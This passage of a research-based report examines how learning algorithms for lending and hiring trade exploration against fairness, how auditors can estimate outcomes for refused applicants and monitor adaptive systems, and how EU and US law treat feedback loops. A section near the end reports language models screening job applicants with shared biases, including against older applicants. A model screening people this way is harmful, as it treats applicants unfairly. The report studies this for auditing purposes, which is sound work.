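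The theorem shows that more data can hurt a minority, but the harm in the example is tiny. If all 2,500 drivers took the wrong bridge, they would lose 2.5 units of reward in total. The proof also shrinks the difference between the bridges as the planned number of drivers grows. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example somewhat pathological for this reason. If the difference stays fixed and the system runs for long enough, the majority's presence no longer harms the minority.

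### Trials on the group with the worst alternative

Baek and Farias describe a more persistent problem. Suppose a lender tests a new repayment plan that is worse for everyone. It costs customers in group A $10 more than their current plan and customers in group B $30 more, because B's current plan is better. Smaller differences take more trials to detect, so finding out that the new plan is worse would take 900 trials with group A alone but only 100 with group B alone.

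| How the lender learns | Trials on A | Trials on B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each group | 900 | 100 | $9,000 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| At the lowest total cost | 900 | 0 | $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| By Nash bargaining | 850 | 50 | $8,500 | $1,500 | $10,000 |

The method with the lowest total regret runs every trial on the group with the worse alternative. That group, A, gains nothing from sharing data, while group B learns from A's trials without running any of its own. Baek and Farias prove that any rule with the lowest possible long-run regret can produce this outcome, and that UCB is such a rule. Their remedy, based on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, maximises the product of the groups' reductions in regret compared with learning alone, here 500 × 1,500. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it spread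 these reductions more evenly between groups with a small increase in total regret.

In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm that can spread mistaken approvals evenly across groups by requiring a lender to approve the same share of each group's would-be defaulters in every round. They prove that this requirement increases regret only slightly.

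### When a greedy rule is enough

If a greedy rule, which always chooses the option that currently looks best, learned as well as a rule that explores, nobody would have to bear the cost of exploration. Raghavan and colleagues show when this is nearly true. In each round, their system chooses among several options, each described by a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features plus noise. Their diversity condition is that every feature of every option also varies slightly at random, so the greedy rule collects varied data without deliberately exploring.

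The greedy rule in their theorem updates its estimates after each batch of Y decisions. If some other rule has regret R(T) after T rounds, averaged over what the weights might plausibly be, the greedy rule's regret is at most

Y · R(T/Y) + a small extra term

The proof shows that the greedy rule always has at least as much information as the other rule would have after 1/Y as many rounds, where Y is the batch size. The greedy rule therefore does "nearly as well" in how fast its regret grows, but the regret itself can be much larger. If the other rule's regret grows as √T, a batch size of 100 makes the bound on the greedy rule's regret ten times as large. Halving the random variation quadruples the batch size needed and so doubles this bound. Under the same condition, the greedy rule's minority regret is at most about Y times that of any other rule, whether or not the majority is present for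 that other rule.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) uses a different condition, for a system that learns separate weights for each of two options. Whatever the current estimates, each option must look best for some share of the people who arrive, and those people must differ from one another in every detail the model uses. The paper also cites tests on 524 public datasets, in which a greedy rule beat a wide range of exploring rules on more than 400.

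Loan applicants are unlikely to meet this condition, however varied they are. Almost every credit model includes a base rate of repayment, and a lender that underestimates it badly enough will judge approval best for nobody and refuse everyone. The condition then fails, and the lender gets no repayment data to correct its estimate. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021) studied this setting and found that an optimistic method matched or beat both greedy and epsilon-greedy rules.

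An employer that interviews the best few applicants for every opening comes closer, because it always learns about somebody. But the applicants it selects must be varied, not just the whole pool. A yes-or-no detail such as group membership also lacks the small random variation that Raghavan and colleagues assume. Candidates in Komiyama and Noda's model have continuously varying characteristics, yet firms can still stop hiring from a group because they estimate the weights on those characteristics separately for each group. Slivkins and colleagues call the belief behind such a trap a decoy. It fits all the data the greedy rule collects and is wrong only about options the rule never selects.

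A large initial sample can make a greedy rule work with separate weights, but *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) notes that this sample can be seen as an exploration phase. The earliest applicants then bear the burden. Bastani and colleagues offer a compromise, Greedy-First, which explores only if a statistical test finds that an option's data are not varied enough. The firm may then explore the option or drop it, and if the option is lending to a particular group, dropping it means excluding that group.

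### Gains and losses for applicants and firms

In the navigation example, the system's objective matches what its users want. Lending and hiring are different because an applicant chosen for exploration usually gets something the firm would otherwise have refused. A job applicant chosen this way may get an interview and then a job, and risks little more than time.

A borrower can end up worse off, with a debt and a damaged credit record. About two thirds of the loans that Monedo made at random went bad. Default rates alone don't show whether the loans did more harm than good. Karlan and Zinman found that the extra loans in South Africa benefited marginal borrowers on average, despite the high interest.

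The risk depends on how far down the ranking a lender explores. For *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023), an online lending platform approved every application for three weeks. It had previously approved 37 percent of first applications, so most first-time applicants probably got loans that it would normally have refused. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes a stricter method that limits the expected share of bad loans among approvals in every round. Smaller trial loans also limit a borrower's debt.

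When places are scarce, a stronger applicant may lose a place to someone chosen for exploration. In the earlier résumé example, a rare detail outweighed a better predicted chance of being hired. The stronger applicant gets nothing in return and probably never finds out. This conflict doesn't arise when a lender has enough money to make every worthwhile loan.

The firm bears the losses from its mistakes immediately and recovers them only if it uses what it learns in enough later decisions. Its competitors may benefit too. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) prove in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* that a firm copying an exploring rival can keep its total regret below a fixed limit, while the regret of a firm learning alone grows with the logarithm of time. The copier only needs to see how often its rival chooses each option, so an employer could learn a lot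 from where a competitor recruits. If firms value different things, seeing those choices is not enough, and the copier needs to know both its rivals' needs and their results.

According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), decision-makers ignore the value of their results to those who come later, and so explore too little. This supports Komiyama and Noda's case for subsidies. A subsidy would compensate the firm, but not a borrower who defaults or an applicant who loses a place.

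### Consent and equal treatment

Bird, Barocas and colleagues, in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, raised the ethical questions about systems that experiment on people automatically, and warned that some common safeguards work poorly against them. Consent is one example. A lender could help an applicant decide by disclosing that the loan is a trial and that its model predicts a high risk of default, but someone with no other source of credit may feel unable to refuse. In hiring, an applicant would readily agree to an exploratory interview, but the person who loses that slot has no say.

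A second objection is that similar people should receive similar decisions. The interview study *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) states this principle for job seekers, whether the decisions come from recruiters or their software. Lee and colleagues, who give the fullest version of the objection, note that random exploration can treat two applicants with identical details differently and can refuse a loan to someone the model expects to repay. They consider this most troubling when the stakes are high and the system makes too few decisions to benefit from what it learns. In one simulation they cite, exploring rules overtook a fixed rule only at the 50th step. People's views of a lottery also depend partly on whether the method of drawing is familiar. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost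 Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, add that exploration may be unethical or even illegal in sensitive areas such as medicine. The legal limits on random lending and hiring decisions are a separate matter.

Defenders of exploration reply that a greedy rule also harms the people it never tries. In the small-lender example, the greedy lender permanently refuses a group in which 80 percent would repay. Lee and colleagues argue that members of a minority shouldn't suffer for gaps in a model's knowledge, especially gaps that past exclusion created. These applicants didn't consent to the greedy rule either. But the strength of this reply depends on how likely the low rating is to be wrong. If a lender already has good evidence that most of the people it refuses would default, further trials harm borrowers and teach it little.

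The argument for lotteries goes further by treating chance as part of fairness. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea that people have claims to a good, such as claims based on need or merit. If two people have equal claims and only one can receive the good, an equal chance respects both. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses the objection that the stronger claim should always win when claims differ, and quotes the reply that if equal claims call for equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance.

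A sharp cut-off treats someone who narrowly misses it differently from someone who narrowly passes, even if the difference between their scores is only noise. A lottery near the cut-off, like the one that Xue and colleagues' rule allows, gives them similar chances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) proposes a lottery in which the chance of selection rises steadily with the score, and proves that a small change in someone's reviews can change their chance only by a limited amount. Two similar applicants may still get different decisions, so the lottery treats them similarly only if similar treatment means similar chances. It also somewhat lowers the quality of the applicants selected, because stronger applicants sometimes lose.

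These arguments support some kinds of exploration better than others. A fair lottery bases chances on people's claims, whereas UCB favours the applicant the firm knows less about when two have equal predictions. The argument from scarcity also fits jobs better than loans. An employer with one vacancy has to disappoint somebody, but a lender with spare money could approve two similar applicants. If it approves only one, at random, the value of what it learns has to justify refusing the other.

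## How to audit a system that keeps learning

A lender that approves some applicants at random loses money when some of them default, but it also collects the data an auditor needs. Without that data, an auditor who compares approval rates or accuracy between groups only once can miss a bias that comes from how the system learns.

One lender's approvals over one period are weak evidence about the rule that produced them, because the same rule can produce very different results from run to run. The system may also behave differently next year, and retraining can remove a property that an auditor has just confirmed. A firm could promise not to change its model during an audit, but *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) calls this too restrictive for general use and examines which kinds of update still leave an audit feasible.

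Missing outcomes cause a different problem. According to research cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing credit models only on approved applicants systematically misstates their accuracy and fairness for the whole applicant pool. The selection rule also biases the outcomes that are recorded. Nie and colleagues proved that recorded averages tend to be too low under rules that favour the options with the best results so far. Shin and colleagues showed that the average tends to be too high for an option that a firm reports because it performed best.

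### Estimating how many refused applicants would repay

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. It approves all 400 above its cut-off and approves each of the other 600 with probability 0.05.

| Applicants | Number | Choice probability | Loans | Repaid | Estimated number who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 400 | 1 | 400 | 360 | 360 |
| Below the cut-off | 600 | 0.05 | 30 | 21 | 420 |
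| All | 1,000 | | 430 | 381 | 780 |

The raw repayment rate is 381 / 430, or 88.6 percent. This overstates how many applicants would repay, because people above the cut-off received most of the loans. To correct it, the auditor divides each result by the probability of the choice that produced it:

estimated repayment rate = (1/N) · Σ y/π

Here N is the number of applicants, including those refused; y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default; and π is the choice probability. The sum covers everyone who got a loan. Each borrower below the cut-off counts 20 times, so the estimate is (360 + 21 × 20) / 1,000, or 78 percent.

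The lender therefore approved 381 of about 780 people who would have repaid, or 49 percent. The raw data can't show this figure, but an auditor can calculate it for each group and compare the results.

The estimate depends heavily on the 30 exploratory loans. The repayment rate below the cut-off is 21 / 30, or 70 percent, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from 54 to 86 percent, and the share of good borrowers who got a loan could be between 43 and 56 percent. Reducing the margin of error for applicants below the cut-off from 16 points to 5 would take about 320 exploratory loans, which would require about 10,800 applicants at this rate of exploration. The same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants would require about 108,000 applicants in total.

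The number of exploratory loans also varies by chance. If the lottery had approved 36 people and 25 had repaid, the formula would estimate that 500 of the 600 people below the cut-off would repay, or 83 percent, although only 69 percent of the 36 borrowers did. Dividing by the sum of the weights (36 × 20 = 720) instead of by 600 removes this error.

When a lender starts exploring, its raw repayment rate falls, here from 90 to 88.6 percent, even if the applicants stay the same. In simulations, Lee and colleagues also found that exploration can change observed fairness metrics. An auditor who compares raw figures from before and after exploration began may therefore find a change that has nothing to do with how the lender treats people.

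The method fails without exploration, because applicants below the cut-off then have no chance of being chosen, and no weighting of the borrowers above it can represent them. Anywhere from none to all of the 600 applicants below the cut-off might have repaid, so the overall repayment rate could be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent, and the share of good borrowers who got a loan anywhere from 37.5 to 100 percent. More applicants would not narrow these ranges. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) excludes UCB for this reason, as UCB never chooses at random. Thompson sampling is suitable as long as the firm can calculate its choice probabilities. An employer that uses UCB could make its system auditable by adding a small lottery.

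Human inconsistency can sometimes replace a lottery. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) relies on it to weight the results of shortlisted candidates, as the résumé study did for interviewees. This works only if selection is partly random, and the auditor has to estimate each person's chance of being selected. If someone's true chance was 2 percent and the auditor estimates 4 percent, that person's result counts half as much as it should.

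### Records the firm has to keep

An auditor who arrives later can do these calculations only if the firm has recorded:

- every applicant, including those it refused, with the details the model used
- the choice probability at the time of the decision, because a later version of the model would give a different one
- whether the choice was exploratory
- the version of the model and of the rule
- the date of the decision, the outcome and the date of the outcome

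Marking exploratory choices lets the auditor check the recorded probabilities. If 600 people each have a recorded probability of 0.05, the lottery should produce between about 20 and 40 loans. If it produces 60, the recorded probability is almost certainly wrong. Staff decisions can cause such errors. In the South African trial, loan officers lent to only 53 percent of the software's picks, so an applicant with a recorded probability of 0.5 had about a 0.27 chance of getting a loan, and probably a higher chance if the officers liked the applicant.

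An audit needs the date of each loan because defaults take time. Suppose that half of all defaults happen within six months. An audit at six months that counts every loan not yet in default as repaid would on average find a repayment rate of 85 percent for the 30 exploratory loans, when the final rate is 70 percent. If the lender began approving one group later than another, that group's loans would look safer only because they are newer. Comparing loans of the same age avoids this. Similarly, the learning algorithm of Kher and colleagues can update its estimate of the gap in approval rates immediately but has to wait for outcomes to update measures such as equality of opportunity.

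The firm should also record what the system optimises. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that the firm revises whenever it changes this objective or the assumptions behind it. For example, changing the reward from profit per loan to repayment could remove a bias against people who take out large loans, and an auditor who didn't know about the change might attribute the improvement to a fairer model.

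### Checking whether an update widened a gap

An auditor can use old versions of the model to test whether updating has helped. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) run the original and updated models on the same new cases and compare the gaps between groups. Their simulations show that such comparisons can easily mislead.

Chance differences make small gaps look larger. Suppose the original model approves half of the good borrowers in both groups, so its true gap is zero. In samples of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other, it will show an average gap of 2 points, because the measure ignores which group is ahead and so chance differences can't cancel out. If the updated model has a true gap of 5 points, the audit will show an average increase of only 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes this figure less variable but doesn't correct the understatement.

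The type of confidence interval also matters. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits and analysed each with two standard intervals of equal width, both based on resampling the data. Switching from one to the other raised the number of correct verdicts from 78 to 376, but it also raised the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the 43 were that updating had reduced the gap when it hadn't. Most audits were inconclusive with either interval. An auditor who picks the interval that gives more definite verdicts may therefore be picking the less reliable one.

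Ceross and Zhu recommend deciding in advance how large a change matters. They also recommend reporting each group's rates separately, because a gap can shrink when the better-treated group starts receiving worse decisions. Their comparison needs outcomes that don't depend on either model's choices. A lender's exploratory loans could provide these, but the confidence intervals would have to account for the weights.

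### Confidence intervals for data from a learning system

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that early luck doesn't affect how much data arrives later. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) gives an example where it does. In a short trial, a system tries two equally good options equally often. It then picks the leader with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In each later round, the variance of an option's weighted result is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if the option won the trial and 1/0.1, or 10, if it lost. The standard error of its estimate is therefore about three times as large after an unlucky start. Across many firms, the estimates follow a mixture of a narrow bell curve and a wide one, so an interval based on a single bell curve doesn't fit them. The unweighted average avoids this particular problem if the trial is short, but not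 if the trial takes up half of all the rounds.

Bibaut and Kallus describe three remedies. An auditor can use weights that even out the variance, such as the square-root weights for epsilon-greedy; use wider confidence intervals that remain valid at every point in time; or work out the estimate's true distribution and base the interval on it.

Several papers from 2026 extend the first approach to conditions that firms are likely to meet. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that LinUCB, a form of UCB that predicts rewards from a weighted sum of details, may never settle into a stable pattern of choices if rewards don't follow such a sum, and standard intervals can then be wrong. The paper offers a weighted estimator that doesn't need a correct model of outcomes, and identifies rules that are stable enough for it. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement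 in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) deals with exploration that shrinks towards zero, and gives less weight to later data the more the system exploits. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) treats the people in the data as the whole population of interest, which suits an auditor who wants to know how one lender treated last year's applicants.

### Monitoring while the system runs

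An auditor who tests a fair system every month, with new data and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that lets an auditor check the results as often as they like.

The test works like a gambler who bets that the system is unfair. The gambler starts with 1 dollar. In each round the auditor draws one applicant from each group, and the gambler's money changes as follows:

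new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ · (a − b))

where a and b are 1 if the applicant from that group is approved and 0 if not, and λ is a bet that the gambler fixes before seeing them. If both groups have the same approval rate, the wealth has no tendency to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore raise the alarm at 20 dollars and keep the total risk of a false alarm, over any length of time, at 5 percent or less.

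Suppose the system approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. The best bet is λ = 0.38, and the wealth typically reaches 20 dollars after about 76 pairs of applicants. With rates of 52.5 and 47.5 percent, it takes about 1,200 pairs, because a gap a quarter as large needs about 16 times as much data. In practice it takes longer because the method has to learn the best bet as it goes.

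Chugg and colleagues tried the betting test on credit, census and health insurance data. At the same rate of false alarms, it usually detected unfair models sooner than ordinary tests on successive batches of data. Repeating an ordinary test without correcting for the repetition was occasionally faster, but only with a very high rate of false alarms. The betting test remains valid when a firm retrains its model, although it may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

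It can also use weighted data, but it is slow when exploration is rare. The bound on the time to detection grows with the square of the largest weight, so halving the exploration probability roughly quadruples the bound. The intervals from Waudby-Smith and colleagues depend on how much the weighted results vary rather than on the largest possible weight, which helps if only a few people have very low choice probabilities. While the current rule is still running, a firm can also use these intervals to estimate how a different rule would have performed. But they assume that the system's decisions don't affect later applicants or their outcomes, which may be untrue if a refusal changes what someone can borrow next.

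### Replay tests

Even perfect records from one firm describe only one run of its rule. As Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, point out, a firm that ran the same learning system twice on the same population would usually get different results. A replay test measures how much they differ when the groups are identical:

1. Simulate two groups of applicants with the same details and the same chance of success, keeping their real relative sizes.
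2. Run the firm's rule on them from the beginning, for as many decisions as the real system has made.
3. Record the difference between the groups' shares of approvals, including which group is ahead.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
5. Report the average difference, its standard deviation, and the proportion of runs in which it exceeds a limit set in advance.

If the greedy lender from the small-lender example has two equally large groups, each with an 80 percent repayment rate, there is a 16 percent chance (0.8 × 0.2) that the first borrower from group A repays, the first from B defaults, and B never gets another loan. Group A is excluded in the same way with the same probability. The lender therefore excludes one of two identical groups from the third round on in at least 32 percent of runs, even though each group gets exactly half the loans on average over all runs. If the lender instead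 tossed a coin to choose the group for each of 1,000 loans, A's share would be between 47 and 53 percent in 95 percent of runs.

Changing one feature at a time can show where a gap between groups comes from. If the gap disappears when the auditor makes the groups equal in size, the rule was penalising the smaller group for providing less data. To test for emergent risk aversion, the auditor can make one group's rewards more variable while keeping the average the same.

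Health researchers have run a test of this kind on the learning algorithm used in HeartSteps, a trial of an app for people with high blood pressure. The algorithm, a form of Thompson sampling, decided whether to send each user a suggestion to be active. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, its estimates had favoured the same choice at least 90 percent of the time, as if it had learned what worked for them. In *Did we personalize?* (2023), Ghosh, Kim and colleagues reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of these users for whom the suggestions made no difference. About 20 percent of the reruns produced more than 18 such users, so the original total could easily have been due to chance.

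The direction of the estimates changed this conclusion. The algorithm had favoured sending the suggestion in 17 of the 18 cases, a higher count than in any of the 500 reruns. The cases that arose by chance were mostly users for whom it favoured not sending one. A replay test of a lending system should likewise report how often each group comes out ahead, because the total number of large gaps can hide a consistent tilt against one group.

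An auditor has to decide how simulated applicants behave. Praharaj and colleagues estimate this behavior from the system's logs, rerun the rule many times, and widen their confidence intervals to allow for errors in the simulator. Their method works for any rule the auditor can run, even without access to its code. Their proof covers the rule's average reward, but the same reruns would also let an auditor estimate the gaps between groups. If the logs contain too little exploration, the auditor has to repeat the test with several plausible repayment rates for people below the cut-off.

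### Separate learners and a shared model

If every employer runs its own system, chance can lead some systems to favour one group and some to favour the other. If five employers favour group A by 20 points and five favour group B by 20, the average gap is zero even though every employer treats the groups very differently. The language models in the hiring game showed a similar pattern.

An audit of many employers should therefore report how much the gaps vary as well as their average. Part of this variation is sampling error, which the auditor can subtract:

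true variance of the gaps ≈ variance of the measured gaps − average squared standard error

If the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 22 points and each has a standard error of 10, the true gaps have a standard deviation of about √(484 − 100), or 20 points. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which American employers were on average 2.1 percent less likely to call back Black applicants, but differed greatly from one another.

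The consequences for applicants change if one vendor's model learns from all its customers together. Suppose five lenders each use the greedy rule from the replay example, and we count only the runs that exclude group B after the first two loans.

| Probability that B is excluded | Five separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| By a given lender | 16% | 16% |
| By at least one lender | 58% | 16% |
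| By all five lenders | 0.01% | 16% |

An audit of a single lender can't distinguish the two cases. If the system explores, sharing lets it collect data five times as fast and correct mistakes sooner. But the auditor then has one run instead of five, so comparing lenders no longer shows how much of a gap is due to chance, and a replay test becomes more important.

Systems from different vendors can also make the same mistakes. Bone and colleagues asked ten medium-sized language models to choose between pairs of job applicants, both before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6 percent before training to 17.3 percent after, and ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent between demographic groups. Much of the agreement probably reflected real differences in qualifications, but the trained models were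 also less likely to pick older applicants. The models did not learn from their own choices, so the experiment is evidence about shared training, not shared feedback. To test learning systems the same way, an auditor could send identical applications to several vendors and count the applicants whom all of them reject.

### Audits without access to the logs

Outsiders can often submit applications and see the decisions, but little else. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test for this situation. The auditor sets the largest acceptable gap, submits one case at a time, and stops when the evidence is strong enough either way or the permitted number of queries runs out.

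In their experiments, audits often ended without a verdict when a system's gap was close to the limit, because a small excess over the limit takes far more data to detect. With approval rates near 50 percent and a limit of 5 points, an ordinary confidence interval needs about 190 applications from each group to show that a 15-point gap is too large, but about 19,000 for a 6-point gap. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions reduced the number of queries in some cases but helped little near the limit. Testing equality of opportunity was harder than comparing approval rates, because the auditor needs applicants known to be good borrowers or workers, and there are fewer of them.

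The test assumes that the model stays the same throughout. Outsiders testing a system that keeps learning would have to finish quickly, then repeat the test with the same applications every few months. A gap that changes direction between tests would suggest that the system is learning from chance outcomes.

Repeated applications can also show whether a system explores. If it approves a certain kind of applicant with probability 0.05, an auditor needs 59 equivalent applications for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one approval. If all 59 are rejected, the system probably explores at a lower rate for such applicants, or not at all.

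Many commercial systems don't allow even this much access. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that requires only query access to a hiring model. The researchers couldn't get that access to vendors' models, so they tested the method on standard models they trained themselves. Outsiders can still send employers pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the callbacks. This comparison can reveal unequal treatment of equally qualified people, but it can't show how many rejected applicants would have succeeded in the job.

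## What the law requires and what regulators could ask

Lawmakers wrote most discrimination law for human decisions and fixed rules, so it does not fit learning systems well. A greedy rule can exclude a group without anyone intending it, and an exploring rule can treat two identical applications differently. The European Union has a provision on feedback loops, but it does not yet apply to lenders and employers. In the United States, federal credit law changed in 2026 and largely no longer covers unintentional exclusion.

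### The European duty to address feedback loops

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, systems that assess people's creditworthiness, filter job applications or evaluate job candidates are high-risk. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loop.

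The greedy lender fits this description well. But the Act sets no numerical limit and doesn't require exploration. A developer could argue that reject inference is a suitable measure, although most of its established methods made almost no difference on Monedo's data.

Periodic retraining may be a bigger gap. Replacing a frozen model every year also creates a feedback loop, but on a narrow reading neither the old model nor the new one "continues to learn". For systems that clearly do, Article 43 does not require a new conformity assessment for changes that the developer specified at the first one. Developers therefore have a reason to document the learning rule, including any exploration rate, before release.

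These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment. The law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the same date for creditworthiness assessment and says the duties were delayed because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

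Under Article 111, a system already on the market by the new date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that launches a learning system in early 2027 could argue that its updates change the model's parameters but not its design. If regulators accept that, the system could keep learning for years without coming under these duties.

### American credit law without the effects test

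The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. From 1977 Regulation B, which implements the act, recognised an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. Under this test, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others and the lender could not justify it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test this year, effective 21 July 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion breaks the law only if it serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

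Suppose a lender using a greedy algorithm stops lending to people with short credit records after one unlucky default, and most of those people belong to one ethnic group. Under the old rule, a refused applicant could have argued that a less harmful alternative, such as UCB, would also have served the lender's interests better. Under the new rule, the exclusion is lawful unless someone intended it.

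The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. It also fears that liability for effects pushes lenders to take race and sex into account when designing their policies. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies were free to look at effects. The proposal drew about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. One industry commenter wrote that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers. Selective labels weaken that argument, because a lender can act on the incentive only if it knows who is creditworthy, and a lender using a greedy rule may never find out.

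Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first, whose plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that analyse lending for bias. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. The blog predicts an appeal and suggests that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

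Disparate-impact liability still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and to other loans under some state laws. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule will probably have its largest effects on credit cards, car finance and personal loans. A learning system is also most practical for these products, because their results usually arrive much sooner than those of a 30-year mortgage.

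Regulation B also requires a lender whose scoring system uses age to revalidate the system periodically on its own data, for example by checking the delinquency rate in each score band. That check has the selective-labels problem. It covers only people who got loans, so it can badly understate the risk of new applicants, as it did in the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues.

### Giving a reason when chance played a part

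Applicants refused credit in the United States are entitled to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which the 2026 rule did not change, the reasons must be ones the lender actually used, and "your score was too low" is not specific enough. How hard it is for an exploring lender to comply depends on where it randomizes.

| Design | Who is refused | Accurate reason |
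|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone above the cut-off, hold a lottery below it | Someone below the cut-off who lost the draw | The credit details that put the score below the cut-off |
| Lottery that spans the cut-off | Possibly someone above it | The draw |
| Epsilon-greedy with refusal as one of the options | Possibly anyone, in an exploratory round | The draw |
| UCB with limited money | Possibly someone with a high predicted chance of repaying | The lender knew less about somebody else |

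The first design is the safest because chance can only add approvals. Nobody who would have got a loan without the lottery loses it, as long as the lender has enough money for both the usual loans and the extra ones. The reasons given for refusals also stay the same. Bounded exploration works this way. In the other designs, "you lost a random draw" would be a true reason, but Regulation B's sample list of reasons contains nothing like it, and an applicant could do nothing to improve their chances in the next draw. A lender that gave a credit-related reason instead would be misstating why it refused the loan.

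### Title VII and the four-fifths rule

The written federal rule is stricter for employers than for lenders. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. If a hiring practice disadvantages one group more than others, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative that meets its needs. An employer that uses a greedy screener is vulnerable to this argument because a plaintiff can propose an exploring rule as the alternative.

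An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, so enforcement will probably depend on rejected applicants bringing their own lawsuits.

The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The ratios here come from applying the rule to the résumé study, counting Black and Hispanic applicants as one group, as Li and colleagues did.

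| Method | Lowest selection rate ÷ highest | Least-selected group |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 0.62 | Black or Hispanic |
| Supervised model | 0.23 | Black or Hispanic |
| UCB model | 0.40 | Asian |
| UCB model without race or gender | 0.73 | White |

All four fall short. The UCB model greatly increased interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants, but an Asian applicant could use the same ratio to challenge it. An employer that explores therefore can't assume that a better record for one group protects it from claims by another. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group need no extra evidence to sue for discrimination.

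The rule also reacts slowly. Suppose a system selects 20 percent of applicants from each of two groups for ten months, then stops selecting anyone from one group. At the end of the year, that group's average rate is 16.7 percent, or 83 percent of the other's. The system passes even though it has excluded the group for two months.

### New York City's audit formula

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses a hiring tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The employer must publish a summary. The main figure is

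impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

The law sets no minimum ratio. An annual figure has the same weakness as the one in the ten-month example, and a system that keeps learning can change a good deal before its next audit.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss most of the effect of an exploration bonus. In the earlier example, raising a small group's scores by 0.3 standard deviations lifts the share interviewed from 5.7 to 10 percent, so the other applicants' rate is 0.57 times the group's. But about 50 percent of the other applicants and 62 percent of the group score above the median, a ratio of 0.81. Employers that interview only the top few percent need the ratio at that cutoff.

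### Colorado and California from January 2027

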